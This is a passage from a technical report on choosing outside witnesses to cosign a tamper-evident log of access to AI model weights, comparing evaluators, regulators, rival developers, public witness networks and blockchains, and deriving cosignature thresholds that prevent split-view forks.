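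Splitting the work makes sense for WhatsApp, since its proofs take a lot of computing and billions of people are waiting for updates. A weight-access log is small enough for a witness to check the proof in microseconds, so the witness should always check before signing. Cloudflare appears to use this safer order for Signal, another messaging app. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit* describes Cloudflare checking each update against everything recorded before it and then signing. Two outside firms do the checking for Signal.

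Cloudflare publishes its signatures for WhatsApp's log, and anyone can download a program to repeat its checks, so users don't depend on WhatsApp to learn what Cloudflare signed. The overseers of a private log could have a similar page behind a login that the developer doesn't control. Cloudflare also lets a log's operator mark the log as disabled, which makes it read-only. The documentation gives honest reasons for this, such as corrupted data, but a developer with something to hide could give the same reasons, close the log and open a new one with a cleaner history. The contract with a witness should let the developer retire a log only after every overseer has the log's final checkpoint, and the new log's first entry should contain that checkpoint.

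### METR as an outside evaluator

Organisations that test AI models are natural candidates for witnesses, since they already deal with developers and their reputation depends on candour. Anthropic's dealings with METR in the autumn of 2026 show how much their position can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) covers the part of the company's August risk report on misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it.

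Anthropic did neither. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but none in the conclusions of the review, which the reviewers describe as relatively lightweight. Still, because of the veto, METR could publish the review only with Anthropic's consent. A witness needs the right to publish without the developer's consent, because its message will come just when the developer most wants to block it.

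The terms had already changed for later work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-level access. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

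| | The October review | Terms announced on 15 October | What a witness needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | One internal report | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Checkpoints and proofs |
| Can the developer block publication? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it require redactions? | Yes, of anything | Yes, in set categories | No |

Anthropic used its right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accepts that the catastrophic risk from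 the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A checkpoint contains no research secrets, so a developer has little reason to ask for a right to redact one. But once the company's lawyers start investigating the 02:14 export, they may claim legal privilege over anything connected with it, including the checkpoint that a witness refused. The contract should state that checkpoints, proofs and failed requests are never privileged.

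The closer access also puts the witness key at risk. An evaluator who works on the developer's laptop, in the developer's office, must not keep a witness key on that machine or be able to reach the witness server from it. METR would have to run the witness on its own equipment, with staff outside the embedded team.

Evaluators are small organisations, and attackers know about them. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A stolen access key runs up a bill that somebody will notice, but a thief who copied a witness key could use it just once, to cosign a false checkpoint for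 one regulator, and METR would see nothing unusual.

### What happens if a witness is captured

Critics of such arrangements worry about capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the company it should be checking. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In financial auditing, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

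This is a serious criticism of METR as a reviewer. If METR softened its judgment to keep its access, readers could not tell, because few others have seen the evidence. METR would be in a stronger position as a witness, because the work needs hardly any staff and Anthropic could remove it only by getting outside approval to change the key server's list of witnesses. The shared building would still matter, since a witness server should not be in a building where a developer's employees come and go.

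The friendships would matter less, because a captured witness does harm only if enough others are captured too. If METR signed both trees, it would add only one cosignature to tree B. Honest witnesses that have signed tree A will refuse to sign tree B, so if the threshold is high enough, tree B won't get the number of cosignatures that a regulator's software requires. A captured witness can also withhold its signature, which may delay an export but does not hide one.

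That defence fails when several witnesses are open to the same pressure. Suppose a developer's witnesses are two of its directors, its auditing firm and an evaluator whose staff work in its offices. The directors share a legal duty and the same lawyers, the firm wants its contract renewed, and the evaluator's main work depends on access that the developer grants. Managers who wanted to hide the export could call all four in an afternoon. At least some of the witnesses therefore have to be parties that the developer does not appoint or pay, and that do not rely on it for access.

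## Regulators, rival developers and public services as witnesses

A developer can't dismiss a government agency, and it doesn't pay its competitors or the volunteers who run public witness servers. Any of them could refuse to sign tree B without losing a client. But governments have their own aims, competitors would like to know how busy the log is, and few volunteers promise to respond at any hour.

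### Public bodies that could run a witness

Several public bodies already deal with AI developers about security, and their powers differ widely.

| Body | Standing | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Documents, and any other information needed to assess compliance |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department, without powers of its own in law | Nothing: developers cooperate by agreement |
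| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of NIST, the federal standards agency | Nothing: developers cooperate by agreement |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Collects reports under a 2025 state law | Reports of serious incidents |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | Will house an AI office under a law that takes effect in January 2027 | Reports of serious incidents, within 72 hours |

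None of these powers entitles a regulator to receive a checkpoint every ten minutes. The Commission's power to request information is better suited to a single demand after an incident than to a continuous feed. In California, the theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the state might never be told about the 02:14 export.

A public witness would therefore need the developer's consent, but the developer can make that consent hard to withdraw. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. If a developer names its outside witnesses in the framework, the state can enforce that commitment. The developer could amend the framework later, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within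 30 days.

Any of these bodies could afford the server. Staffing is harder, because round-the-clock cover takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks. An agency would do best to give the witness to a team that already keeps other servers running. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, launched a Randomness Beacon in 2013 that publishes a signed and dated random number every minute, each linked by a hash to the one before. Cosigning a checkpoint every ten minutes is a similar job. The European Commission signs the EU's master list of approved trust services, so it knows how to guard a signing key, but it reissues that list far less often than every ten minutes.

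Government shutdowns can threaten the uptime of witnesses run by US agencies. During the shutdown that began in December 2018, the internet security firm Netcraft counted more than 80 expired security certificates on government websites. Another shutdown, in autumn 2025, lasted 43 days. A witness server can run unattended for weeks, but if a disk failed during a shutdown, nobody would be reading the alarms and the disk might go unrepaired for weeks.

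### What a government's signature adds

A public body that holds a conflicting pair of checkpoints can do more with it than other witnesses can. An auditing firm can show the pair to the other overseers, but the AI Office could also demand the text of both versions of entry 6. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving false information in reply to such a demand. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about a matter it handles is generally a crime, so a manager who sent tree B to CAISI would run a personal risk that sending it to a university might not carry.

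Agencies are also durable. The UK institute and CAISI both continued to operate after changing their names and emphasis in 2025, and an agency that is replaced can pass its witness key to its successor along with its files.

A regulator that runs its own witness can also detect a split view without trusting any other witness, if the key server releases exports only with the regulator's cosignature. To get the weights out, the operator then has to submit tree A to the regulator's machine, and the regulator will notice if anyone later offers it tree B. The same is true of every overseer whose cosignature is always required. But an outage at any one of them stops exports, so a developer is unlikely to require all six overseers' cosignatures for every export.

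### When the government has a stake

Governments can come into conflict with the companies they oversee. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

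CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, but both departments answer to the president. If CAISI had been a witness to Anthropic's log during the dispute, the administration could have used its cosignature as a bargaining tool. CAISI could not have forged a checkpoint without Anthropic's key, but it could have stopped signing, which would have delayed exports if the key server required its cosignature. It could also have presented a harmless 409 reply as evidence of tampering. Anthropic could have dismissed a genuine alarm as more retaliation, and after the California ruling many people would have believed the company.

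A government may want overseers to see the false tree. The 02:14 export, for example, might have gone to an intelligence agency under a secret order. Such orders exist for other kinds of data. In January 2025, the British government ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted customer backups, under a law that barred Apple from confirming it had received the order. A similar order for model weights would give the developer a legal reason to show its overseers tree B, and officials might instruct a witness in the same government to sign it. They would have much less power over a witness in another country, so two public witnesses from different countries give better protection than two from the same one.

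Government systems also attract spies. In 2023, intruders in Microsoft's email service read the messages of the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI. Such an intruder could learn from an unpadded log when a developer loaded a new model across its clusters. An unscheduled gap between checkpoints might reveal that the developer had noticed a break-in. Journalists and competitors can also request documents from public bodies under freedom-of-information laws, and officials have to justify withholding them.

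With fixed intervals and enough dummy entries, as described earlier, the checkpoints reveal very little to a spy who steals them or a journalist who requests them. A developer should have both measures in place before it connects a government witness.

### Rival developers

A rival AI developer has engineers on call at night, experience guarding valuable keys and a good understanding of what stolen weights are worth. It also has a commercial motive to report wrongdoing, since proof that a competitor had falsified its security records would win customers. Rivals have checked each other's work before, as when Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results.

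Some AI developers are partly owned by their rivals. Google and Amazon have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025. Google would lose money from a scandal at Anthropic, and it also rents computing power to Anthropic. A developer that wants a rival witness with something to gain from exposing it should choose one that owns none of its shares.

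The log's size is the main thing a competitor could learn. Padding every ten-minute interval to 1,024 entries, as suggested earlier, hides ordinary variation, but a jump to 2,048 would reveal that traffic had exceeded 1,024 entries in an interval. Padding to 4,096 would leave room for more than ten times the average traffic. The log would then gain about 215 million entries a year, or 108 gigabytes at 500 bytes each, and the longest inclusion proof would have 28 hashes instead of 26. The extra storage and longer proofs are a small burden, worth accepting to keep a competitor from estimating how heavily a developer uses its models.

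Competition lawyers will also want to examine the arrangement, because competitors that exchange information about their output or plans can break US and EU law. The size of an unpadded log is a rough guide to a developer's output and plans. In 2014, however, the two US antitrust agencies stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to be a problem, and hashes from a padded log contain far less information than a typical threat report.

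Refusing to sign may carry more legal risk than sharing hashes. If three rivals stopped cosigning on the day a fourth launched a model, the fourth might accuse them of a boycott. Software that signs automatically under published rules would make that accusation harder to sustain.

Rivals could also choose not to report each other's forks. If companies A and B are each other's witnesses, A may keep quiet about B's fork because B could later find one of A's. Developers can avoid this by not pairing up as mutual witnesses. Among five developers there are ten pairs, and if only one company in each pair acts as witness for the other, every developer can have two rival witnesses without being a witness for either of them. A small group of companies may still prefer silence, especially if a scandal at one could bring stricter rules for all. Each witness should therefore automatically post every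 request it refuses to the overseers' mailing list, so that no manager has to decide whether to report it.

The opposite danger is that a rival raises a false alarm. It can't forge a conflicting pair of signed checkpoints, but it could overstate the significance of a 409 reply or a missing proof. The overseers should agree that a rival may not publicise either until another overseer has repeated the request.

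### From certificate logs to rival certificate authorities

Meiklejohn and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the operators of certificate logs could act as witnesses for each other, since Chrome's rules already required them to be independent organisations. Some operators now run witnesses, but the proposal never became part of Certificate Transparency. Browsers don't require witness cosignatures on certificate logs, so an operator gains little by collecting them.

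Chrome plans to make competitors cosign each other's logs in its next system, Merkle Tree Certificates. Benjamin (2025) explains in *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* that each certificate authority will log only the certificates it has issued, and will certify everything in a checkpoint by signing it. The authority will write and sign its own log, as an AI developer does with a weight-access log, and outside cosigners will do the job of today's certificate logs.

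*Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* (DeBlasio, April 2026) describes a plan in which a full-sized certificate needs a cosignature from the certificate authority that issues it and another from a mirror run by a different organisation. A mirror is a witness that also keeps a copy of the log and serves it to others. Chrome expects certificate authorities, at least at first, to run mirrors that all their competitors can use. DeBlasio's reason is that few organisations have an incentive to run a certificate log, and finding enough capacity has been difficult for years.

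By late 2026 the plan was still being tested. Chrome's first experiment, with Cloudflare, used no outside witnesses or mirrors, according to slides from Transparency.dev, a website for people who build such logs. In *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, Clements (2026) announced a further test phase, which takes applications from July and requires every participant to contribute a mirror. Production is due to start in early 2027. Google (2026) intends to begin with organisations that already run certificate logs, because they have shown they can keep such a service available.

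Clements also gave reliability figures that a contract with a witness could borrow. Chrome will look for at least 99% uptime over any 30 days, and no more than three consecutive days with daily uptime below 99.9%. At 99% uptime, a witness could be down for 7.2 hours in 30 days and miss about 43 ten-minute checkpoints.

Chrome's minimum of one outside cosignature would be too low for a private log. If a certificate authority forked its log and got a different mirror to sign each branch, browsers would accept both. But Benjamin points out that both branches would be public, because each mirror serves the entries of the branch it has signed. Rivals that witness a weight-access log hold only hashes, not the log's entries, so if one signed tree A and another signed tree B, nobody could find the hidden export in the rivals' records. The overseers would have to compare the signed roots, or require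 enough cosignatures that two trees could not both qualify.

The other difference is that Chrome can shut out a certificate authority that refuses to run a mirror. Nobody has comparable power over AI developers, though a regulator, an insurer or a group of large customers might make mutual witnessing a condition of doing business.

### The public witness network

Operators of other transparency logs have built the Witness Network (witness-network.org), a shared pool of witnesses that anyone can apply to use. Valsorda describes it as a collection of public witnesses and an open list of logs for them to follow. To add his log of encryption keys, he submitted three lines to the list: the log's name and public key, a limit of 1,440 requests a day, and an email address. A handful of witnesses then configured themselves to accept his log. The service is free because a witness costs little to run.

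The lists have different capacities, and the name of one suggests a limit of ten requests a second for 4,000 logs, or 216 requests a day for each log. A weight-access log with ten-minute checkpoints needs 144 a day, plus a few retries, so it would fit within its share.

Reliability is a bigger obstacle than capacity. Google's TrustFabric team, which also maintains Google's certificate logs, offers witnesses at several service levels. The development witnesses may disappear, change keys or lose their data without notice. The staging witnesses are more stable and are meant for trials under realistic conditions. The team monitors them, but nobody is called outside working hours if one fails.

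Valsorda's company, Geomys, also runs a staging witness. *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness runs the latest development version of its software and has a fair chance of hitting bugs. IPng Networks, a small Swiss network company that also runs certificate logs, has a testing witness and a staging witness. It has tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second.

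The logging project Sigsum has three witnesses that it considers ready for production, according to Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*.

| Who runs it | Most advanced witness | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google (TrustFabric) | Staging, with production in preparation | Best effort, or a service agreement by negotiation |
| Geomys | Staging | Monitored, but without alerts to anyone's phone; signing keys held in software |
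| IPng Networks | Staging, with no launch date for production | Best effort; support until December 2029, with new keys every year |
| Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis | Production | Part of Sigsum's standard policy; one parent company owns all three |

The shared parent matters more than the word "production". Rudberg acknowledges it as a weakness of the policy and expects later versions to add more independent witnesses. Until then, someone with authority over the parent could put pressure on all three. Outsiders also have difficulty establishing whether operators are independent. System Transparency's *What happened at CT days 2020?* (2020) observed that independence can involve an operator's organisation, country and infrastructure suppliers, and that Google planned to take log operators' word for it. Chrome's policy for certificate logs requires operators to report any change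 in their independence. A weight-access log's contracts should include the same duty, and the overseers should ask each witness who owns it and whose computers it uses.

Google is an awkward case because it runs some of the best-supported public witnesses, competes with every other large AI developer and owns part of Anthropic. A developer that used one witness from Google's TrustFabric and another from Google DeepMind would be relying on the reputation of a single organisation, even though the witnesses ran on separate servers.

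A witness that loses its data is dangerous because it could then sign tree B after signing tree A. Valsorda's policy for his keyserver requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses. One of the three is a Google development witness that may be reset at any time, and another belongs to his own company. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a weight-access log should not count cosignatures from either kind of witness.

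Annual key changes also create work, because each one needs outside approval before the key server's list can change. Sigsum handles changes for its own users by giving each list of witnesses and cosignature rules a permanent name and issuing any new version under a new name. But its tools also let an organisation install its own policy file, which overrides any built-in policy of the same name. An administrator at the developer could therefore swap the witnesses without changing the name that overseers see, so overseers should compare a hash of the policy file instead.

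The overseers can also test the witnesses. Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring* describes a service that submits a fixed checkpoint to a witness and checks that the witness returns a fresh, valid signature. This helps distinguish a witness that is down from an operator that has stopped submitting checkpoints. The service doesn't test whether the witness would refuse a fork. The overseers could test this with a small dummy log of their own, by submitting two conflicting checkpoints every few months and checking that the witness signs only one.

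### Would a public service accept a private log?

Nothing technical prevents a public witness from cosigning a private log, since the witness receives the same hashes either way. Valsorda applied without stating who could read his entries. It is less clear whether volunteers would want to help. They offer free cosignatures as a public benefit, and some may object to supporting a wealthy company whose log the public can't read. Others may think that the weights of a powerful AI model need watching.

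The developer also has reasons to hesitate, because the open list would show the log's name, expected request rate and a contact address. A neutral name would hide the owner from casual readers, though perhaps not from the witness, which can see where requests come from. Geomys also publishes request counts, errors and the latest size for every log its witness follows. Anyone, including the competitors and spies discussed above, could then chart the growth of an unpadded weight-access log from day to day.

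A paid service is more realistic. Google invites enquiries about service agreements, and Cloudflare already signs the logs of WhatsApp and Signal. The IETF slides *Updates in witness ecosystem* (2024) describe Plexi, Cloudflare's open-source software for this work, as a combination of auditor and witness, and list timestamping, backup and compliance among the guarantees a third party could offer. A contract could require the provider to keep the log's size confidential, have someone on call, and check consistency before every signature.

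The developer would then be paying the witness, as it would an auditing firm, but the fee would be tiny for a large infrastructure company. Free public witnesses are still useful as extras, even if the key server doesn't depend on them, because each one that signs tree A makes it harder for anyone to pretend later that tree B was the only log.

### Fifteen devices, one organisation

Google's TrustFabric team has also tried having other people run witnesses. Its earlier project, OmniWitness, was software that volunteers ran on their own machines. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, published in November 2024, keeping the software and the list of logs up to date on every machine proved difficult. The team therefore built the ArmoredWitness, a small plug-in device with open-source hardware and software. When the article was published, 15 custodians around the world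 had one.

A custodian can verify what the device is running. Anyone can rebuild its software from the published source and compare the result, every update appears in a public log, and the device checks each stage of its software as it starts up. The custodian keeps it powered and connected but has little influence over what it signs. A trustee or director who can't look after a server could keep such a device at home or in a lawyer's office, and so host a witness without giving the developer's IT staff control of it.

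Fifteen devices are still not fifteen independent witnesses. Transparency.dev names the operator, TrustFabric, as the only reputational unit behind the network, meaning the organisation whose reputation backs its signatures. A faulty official update could affect every device, and someone who wanted a false signature could pressure one team instead of fifteen custodians. The public record of updates makes a malicious one risky for an attacker, but somebody has to examine each update before the devices use it. An AI developer that supplied similar devices to its overseers would be the organisation behind all of them, so the overseers should choose another supplier and have their own engineer check each update.

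### Newspapers and blockchains

A developer might offer to publish its root hash where everyone can see it, a practice older than Certificate Transparency. In 1995 the US company Surety began printing a weekly hash in the classified pages of the *New York Times* to establish the dates of its customers' documents. Nobody can recall and alter every printed copy, so a published root proves that the entries it covers existed by that day.

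Printing the log's root in a newspaper doesn't prove that the entries under that root are the only ones. The newspaper's staff will not ask for a consistency proof, so a developer that keeps two versions of the tree can print one root one week and the other the next, or buy space in two newspapers. It can then direct each overseer to the notice that matches the tree they were shown.

The overseers can prevent this by agreeing on one page of one newspaper and one notice a week. Each overseer's software must also verify that the printed root extends the previous one and is consistent with the overseer's own checkpoints. The director and the regulator then compare checkpoints through the newspaper. The operator can still fork the log just after a notice appears and use both trees until the next notice, which gives a thief up to seven days.

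A blockchain is faster, because a Bitcoin transaction can carry a 32-byte root and a new block appears about every ten minutes. On its own, this has the same weakness as the newspaper, because the operator can put the two roots in separate transactions. In 2017 Alin Tomescu and Srinivas Devadas, of MIT, proposed a remedy called Catena. Each new statement has to spend a small sum left over from the transaction that carried the last one. Bitcoin's rules prevent anyone from spending the same sum twice, so the operator would have to defeat that protection to publish two rival sequences of roots.

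An overseer who knows the first transaction can follow the sequence using only the log's own transactions and the header of each block, instead of storing the whole blockchain. At 80 bytes each, the headers totaled nearly 80 megabytes by late 2026. Bitcoin's computers don't check consistency proofs, so overseers must still verify that each root extends the previous one.

The delay is a problem for exports. People often wait for six blocks, or about an hour, before they treat a transaction as final, and a key server without an internet connection would need someone to bring it the block headers. Catena is therefore a poor substitute for witnesses that respond in seconds, but it is a good backup because a blockchain has no single operator whom a manager could ask to sign something else. A root published there once a day would expose a fork even if every witness had colluded, as long as the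 overseers checked their own trees against it.

### How the candidates compare

None of the candidates passes all five tests from the previous section, but they fail for different reasons, so some can complement each other. For example, a regulator that has strong powers but is slow to make repairs complements a rival developer that has good engineers but mixed motives.

| Candidate | Independence | Control of the key | Uptime | Motive | Legal freedom |
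|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent director | Weak: shares duties and lawyers with the board | Weak if company IT staff are involved | Poor without an outside host | Mixed: may be a defendant after a theft | Needs release from confidentiality |
| Trustee outside the board | Fair: may be offered a job, or overruled | Good with an outside host | Poor without an outside host | Fair: has a use for the log, but may avoid a dispute | Needs written permission |
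| Auditing firm | Fair: the developer pays it | Good | Good | Good: other clients rely on its name | Depends on the contract |
| Outside evaluator | Fair: needs access to the developer's models | Good if kept off the developer's machines | Fair: small staff | Mixed: values both candour and access | Depends on the contract |
| Regulator with legal powers | Good, except in a political dispute | Good, but a target for spies | Fair: repairs may be slow | Good, unless its government wants secrecy | Good, unless secrecy laws apply |
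| Government institute without powers | Fair: relies on developers' cooperation | Good, but a target for spies | Fair: shutdowns in the US | Mixed: wants cooperation to continue | Depends on the agreement and secrecy laws |
| Rival developer | Good if it owns no shares | Good | Good | Mixed: gains from exposure, but fears retaliation | Needs rules that competition lawyers accept |
| Paid infrastructure company | Fair: the developer pays it | Good | Good | Good: other customers rely on its name | Depends on the contract |
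| Free public witness | Good, unless a rival runs it | Varies: some keys are only in software | Poor to fair: mostly best effort | Fair: little stake in this log | Good: no duty of confidentiality |
| Newspaper or blockchain | Good | No witness key | Weekly for a newspaper, about an hour for a blockchain | None: somebody else must compare the roots | Good: the root is already public |

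## How many witnesses, and how many must sign

Suppose a weight-access log has seven witnesses. If checkers accept any three cosignatures, the operator can get three witnesses to sign tree A and three others to sign tree B, without any witness breaking the rules. If checkers require all seven, one crashed witness server stops every export. Two inequalities determine which thresholds between these extremes are safe.

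### The overlap rule

Let n be the number of witnesses, k the threshold, and f the number of dishonest witnesses, who will sign both trees if the operator asks. Each tree needs k signers, so the two groups have 2k members, counting anyone who signed both trees twice. There are only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n of them must have signed both. Honest witnesses never do that, so a split view is impossible if

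2k − n > f

With seven witnesses and a threshold of five, any two groups of five share at least three members. A split view therefore requires at least three dishonest witnesses to sign both trees. Three are enough, because the operator can show each tree to two of the four honest witnesses, giving each tree five signatures.

Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign anything. Signing continues without them if k ≤ n − f. Both conditions can hold only if 2(n − f) > n + f, which simplifies to n > 3f. The log therefore needs at least four witnesses to tolerate one dishonest witness, seven to tolerate two, and ten to tolerate three.

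Honest witnesses also go offline, so it helps to count absences separately from dishonest signing. A log needs at least d + 2u + 1 witnesses to withstand d witnesses that sign both trees and u that are absent for any reason. It therefore needs two more witnesses for each additional absence it must withstand, but only one more for each additional dishonest signer.

The table below shows the options for seven witnesses. The last column assumes ten-minute checkpoints, independent outages and 99% uptime for each witness, which is the minimum uptime Chrome plans to ask of its mirrors.

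| Threshold | Dishonest signers it withstands | Absences it withstands | Failed rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 of 7 | 4 | 1 | 107 |
| 7 of 7 | 6 | 0 | 3,571 |

Requiring all seven witnesses to sign is the safest option against a fork, because a single honest witness prevents it. But about one round in 15 would fail, and any witness, including a government agency in a dispute with the developer, could halt exports.

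### Two published versions of the rule

Meiklejohn and colleagues proved the overlap rule as a lemma in 2020. With N = VF + 1 witnesses, of whom F are dishonest, they set the threshold at Q = (V + 1)F/2 + 1. Replacing VF with N − 1 gives Q = (N + F + 1)/2. Two groups of that size share at least F + 1 witnesses, so at least one shared witness is honest. For N = 7 and F = 2, the threshold is five. The thresholds of 16, 55 and 15 in their simulations come from the same formula, rounded up.

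Their second result is that each honest witness needs an uptime of at least (Q + F)/N, since Q honest witnesses must be online if the F dishonest ones ignore all requests. When N = 3F + 1, that fraction is 1, or 100% uptime. In a five-of-seven arrangement, for example, if two witnesses refuse, the other five must all be online. With nine witnesses, two of them dishonest, the threshold is six and the required uptime falls to 89%.

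The theorem guarantees only that checkers will eventually get a new checkpoint. It also assumes that a fixed share of witnesses is online at any moment, but real outages are less regular. Five honest witnesses with 99% uptime would all be online in about 95% of rounds, so about one export in twenty would have to wait for another round.

Möller reached the same rule by considering the attacker's best strategy, which is to show one tree to half of the honest witnesses and the other tree to the other half, and have all the dishonest witnesses sign both. He then found that the smallest threshold k that is safe even if n − k witnesses are dishonest is ⌊2n/3⌋ + 1.

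| Witnesses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest safe threshold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Dishonest witnesses tolerated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A log with fewer than four witnesses therefore has no redundancy. Möller also warns against thresholds below those in the table. A five-of-eight rule tolerates only one dishonest witness, so it needs seven honest ones, though people might assume that five are enough. With only five, the three dishonest witnesses could sign both trees and the honest ones could divide two and three, giving the trees five and six cosignatures.

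### Why real policies use bare majorities

In Sigsum's tools, a policy is a short text file that lists the public keys of accepted logs and witnesses and specifies which cosignatures a checker requires. Several policies that people have used or proposed fall well short of the numbers in Möller's table.

| Policy | Where it comes from | Signers the two trees must share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | Valsorda's log of encryption keys, and a Sigsum test policy | 1 |
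| 3 of 5 | Simon Josefsson's draft for a release of GNU inetutils, a set of network programs | 1 |
| 8 of 15 | Rasmus Dahlberg's suggestion for the same release | 1 |

If a log requires signatures from a bare majority of an odd number of witnesses, its operator needs only one dishonest witness to carry out a split-view attack. Going from three witnesses to fifteen doesn't change that. In Valsorda's demonstration, his own company runs both the log and one of the three witnesses. It could sign two conflicting trees itself and show a different one to each of the other two witnesses, so it wouldn't need an outside accomplice.

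The people who use these policies know about the weakness. In January 2025, Möller described how one compromised device could defeat the eight-of-15 policy by signing both trees, with seven honest witnesses signing each. He still thought the policy was a reasonable starting point, because all fifteen witnesses were Google's ArmoredWitness devices and the easiest attack was probably a bad software update, which a higher threshold would do little to stop.

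The other reason is availability. Rudberg reproduces a two-of-three test policy with a comment that gives "reasonable reliability" as the policy's aim. A software publisher needs cosignatures only on the day of a release, but it may publish the policy months earlier, and users should be able to check the next release with the same file. If the policy required every witness to sign, a single witness that closed in the meantime would block the release. Rudberg also shows a policy for the encryption program age that carried this risk because it required cosignatures from both of its two test witnesses.

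These reasons are weaker for a weight-access log. The developer can pay for reliable witnesses and, with outside approval, update the key server's policy itself. Overseers also suspect the developer, and if only a bare majority of witnesses had to sign, it would need just one dishonest witness to carry out a split-view attack.

### Different thresholds for the key server and the monitor

Dahlberg replied to Möller's attack that the eight-of-15 policy was for users who verify software, and that a monitor should behave differently. The overlap rule explains why this can work. If a checker requires *a* cosignatures and a monitor requires *b* from the same *n* witnesses, the two groups share at least *a* + *b* − *n* witnesses, and this overlap must exceed *f*.

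Valsorda gives an example in which a checker needs cosignatures from three of ten witness operators. To rule out a split view, monitors must periodically receive cosignatures from at least eight. The two groups share at least 3 + 8 − 10 = 1 operator, which is enough if all the operators are honest. If one might be dishonest, monitors need cosignatures from nine.

A monitor can require more cosignatures than the key server because exports don't wait for it. The auditing firm that reads a weight-access log could require all seven witnesses to cosign its copy at least once a day. A witness that misses a round covers the same entries when it signs a later checkpoint. If the key server requires five cosignatures, the five witnesses that provide them must also sign the firm's copy, so the firm would catch a fork even if four witnesses were dishonest. But it might catch the fork as much as a day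 after the weights had left, so the key server still needs a safe threshold of its own.

This works only if the firm knows which policy the key server applies. Möller (2024), in *What verification info should a sigsum submitter publish?*, notes that if a witness disappears from a monitor's view, it could be cosigning a different tree. Whether the monitor should raise an alarm depends on how many cosignatures other checkers require. If the key server and the firm used lists with no witness in common, the operator could show a different tree to the witnesses on each list, even if every witness were honest.

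Möller also explains why a checker must verify the log's own signature as well as the cosignatures. Honest witnesses will cosign any log they have agreed to follow, so a developer could open a second log, record the 02:14 export there and present a fully cosigned checkpoint to the key server. The auditing firm would miss the export if it read only the first log. The key server's policy must therefore accept only checkpoints signed by the log that the firm monitors.

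The firm should also make sure its software checks the cosignatures. The manual for Sigsum's monitoring program describes the program as unfinished and warns that it doesn't verify witness cosignatures or save anything between runs. A monitor running it unchanged could read every entry of tree B and report no problems.

### Keys that fail together

The f in the overlap rule counts cosignatures, so an organisation that runs three witnesses adds three to f if it becomes dishonest. In a five-of-seven arrangement, nobody should be able to control more than two witnesses.

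Certificate Transparency also had to decide how logs should differ from one another. *Log diversity requirements group at the CT policy days* (Messeri, 2017) lists the operator's organisation, country and infrastructure, the log's software, and the staff who can reach the machines. Browsers mostly require only that the organisations differ. *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) explains that a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs receipts from two distinct log operators, so two logs run by the same operator aren't enough.

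Witnesses can be independent in one respect but not in others. Coproduct's *Split-Trust* shows how to run three witnesses in three different clouds and require two to sign. This protects against an outage at one cloud provider, but in the example a single owner runs all three witnesses and could make them sign anything.

Shared software is easier to overlook. Torchwood (2026) is an open-source toolkit that includes witness software. Sigsum told everyone who used Sigsum's installation scripts to upgrade Torchwood because two of the toolkit's tools had bugs. Sigsum didn't report that any witness had signed a fork. But if several witnesses ran software with the timing fault described earlier, the log operator could get them all to sign both trees, even if their owners were honest.

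With seven witnesses and no more than two running the same software package, a log would need four packages, which may be more than a developer can find. A practical substitute is to run the dummy-log test suggested earlier, with both checkpoints arriving at exactly the same moment, and repeat it after every update.

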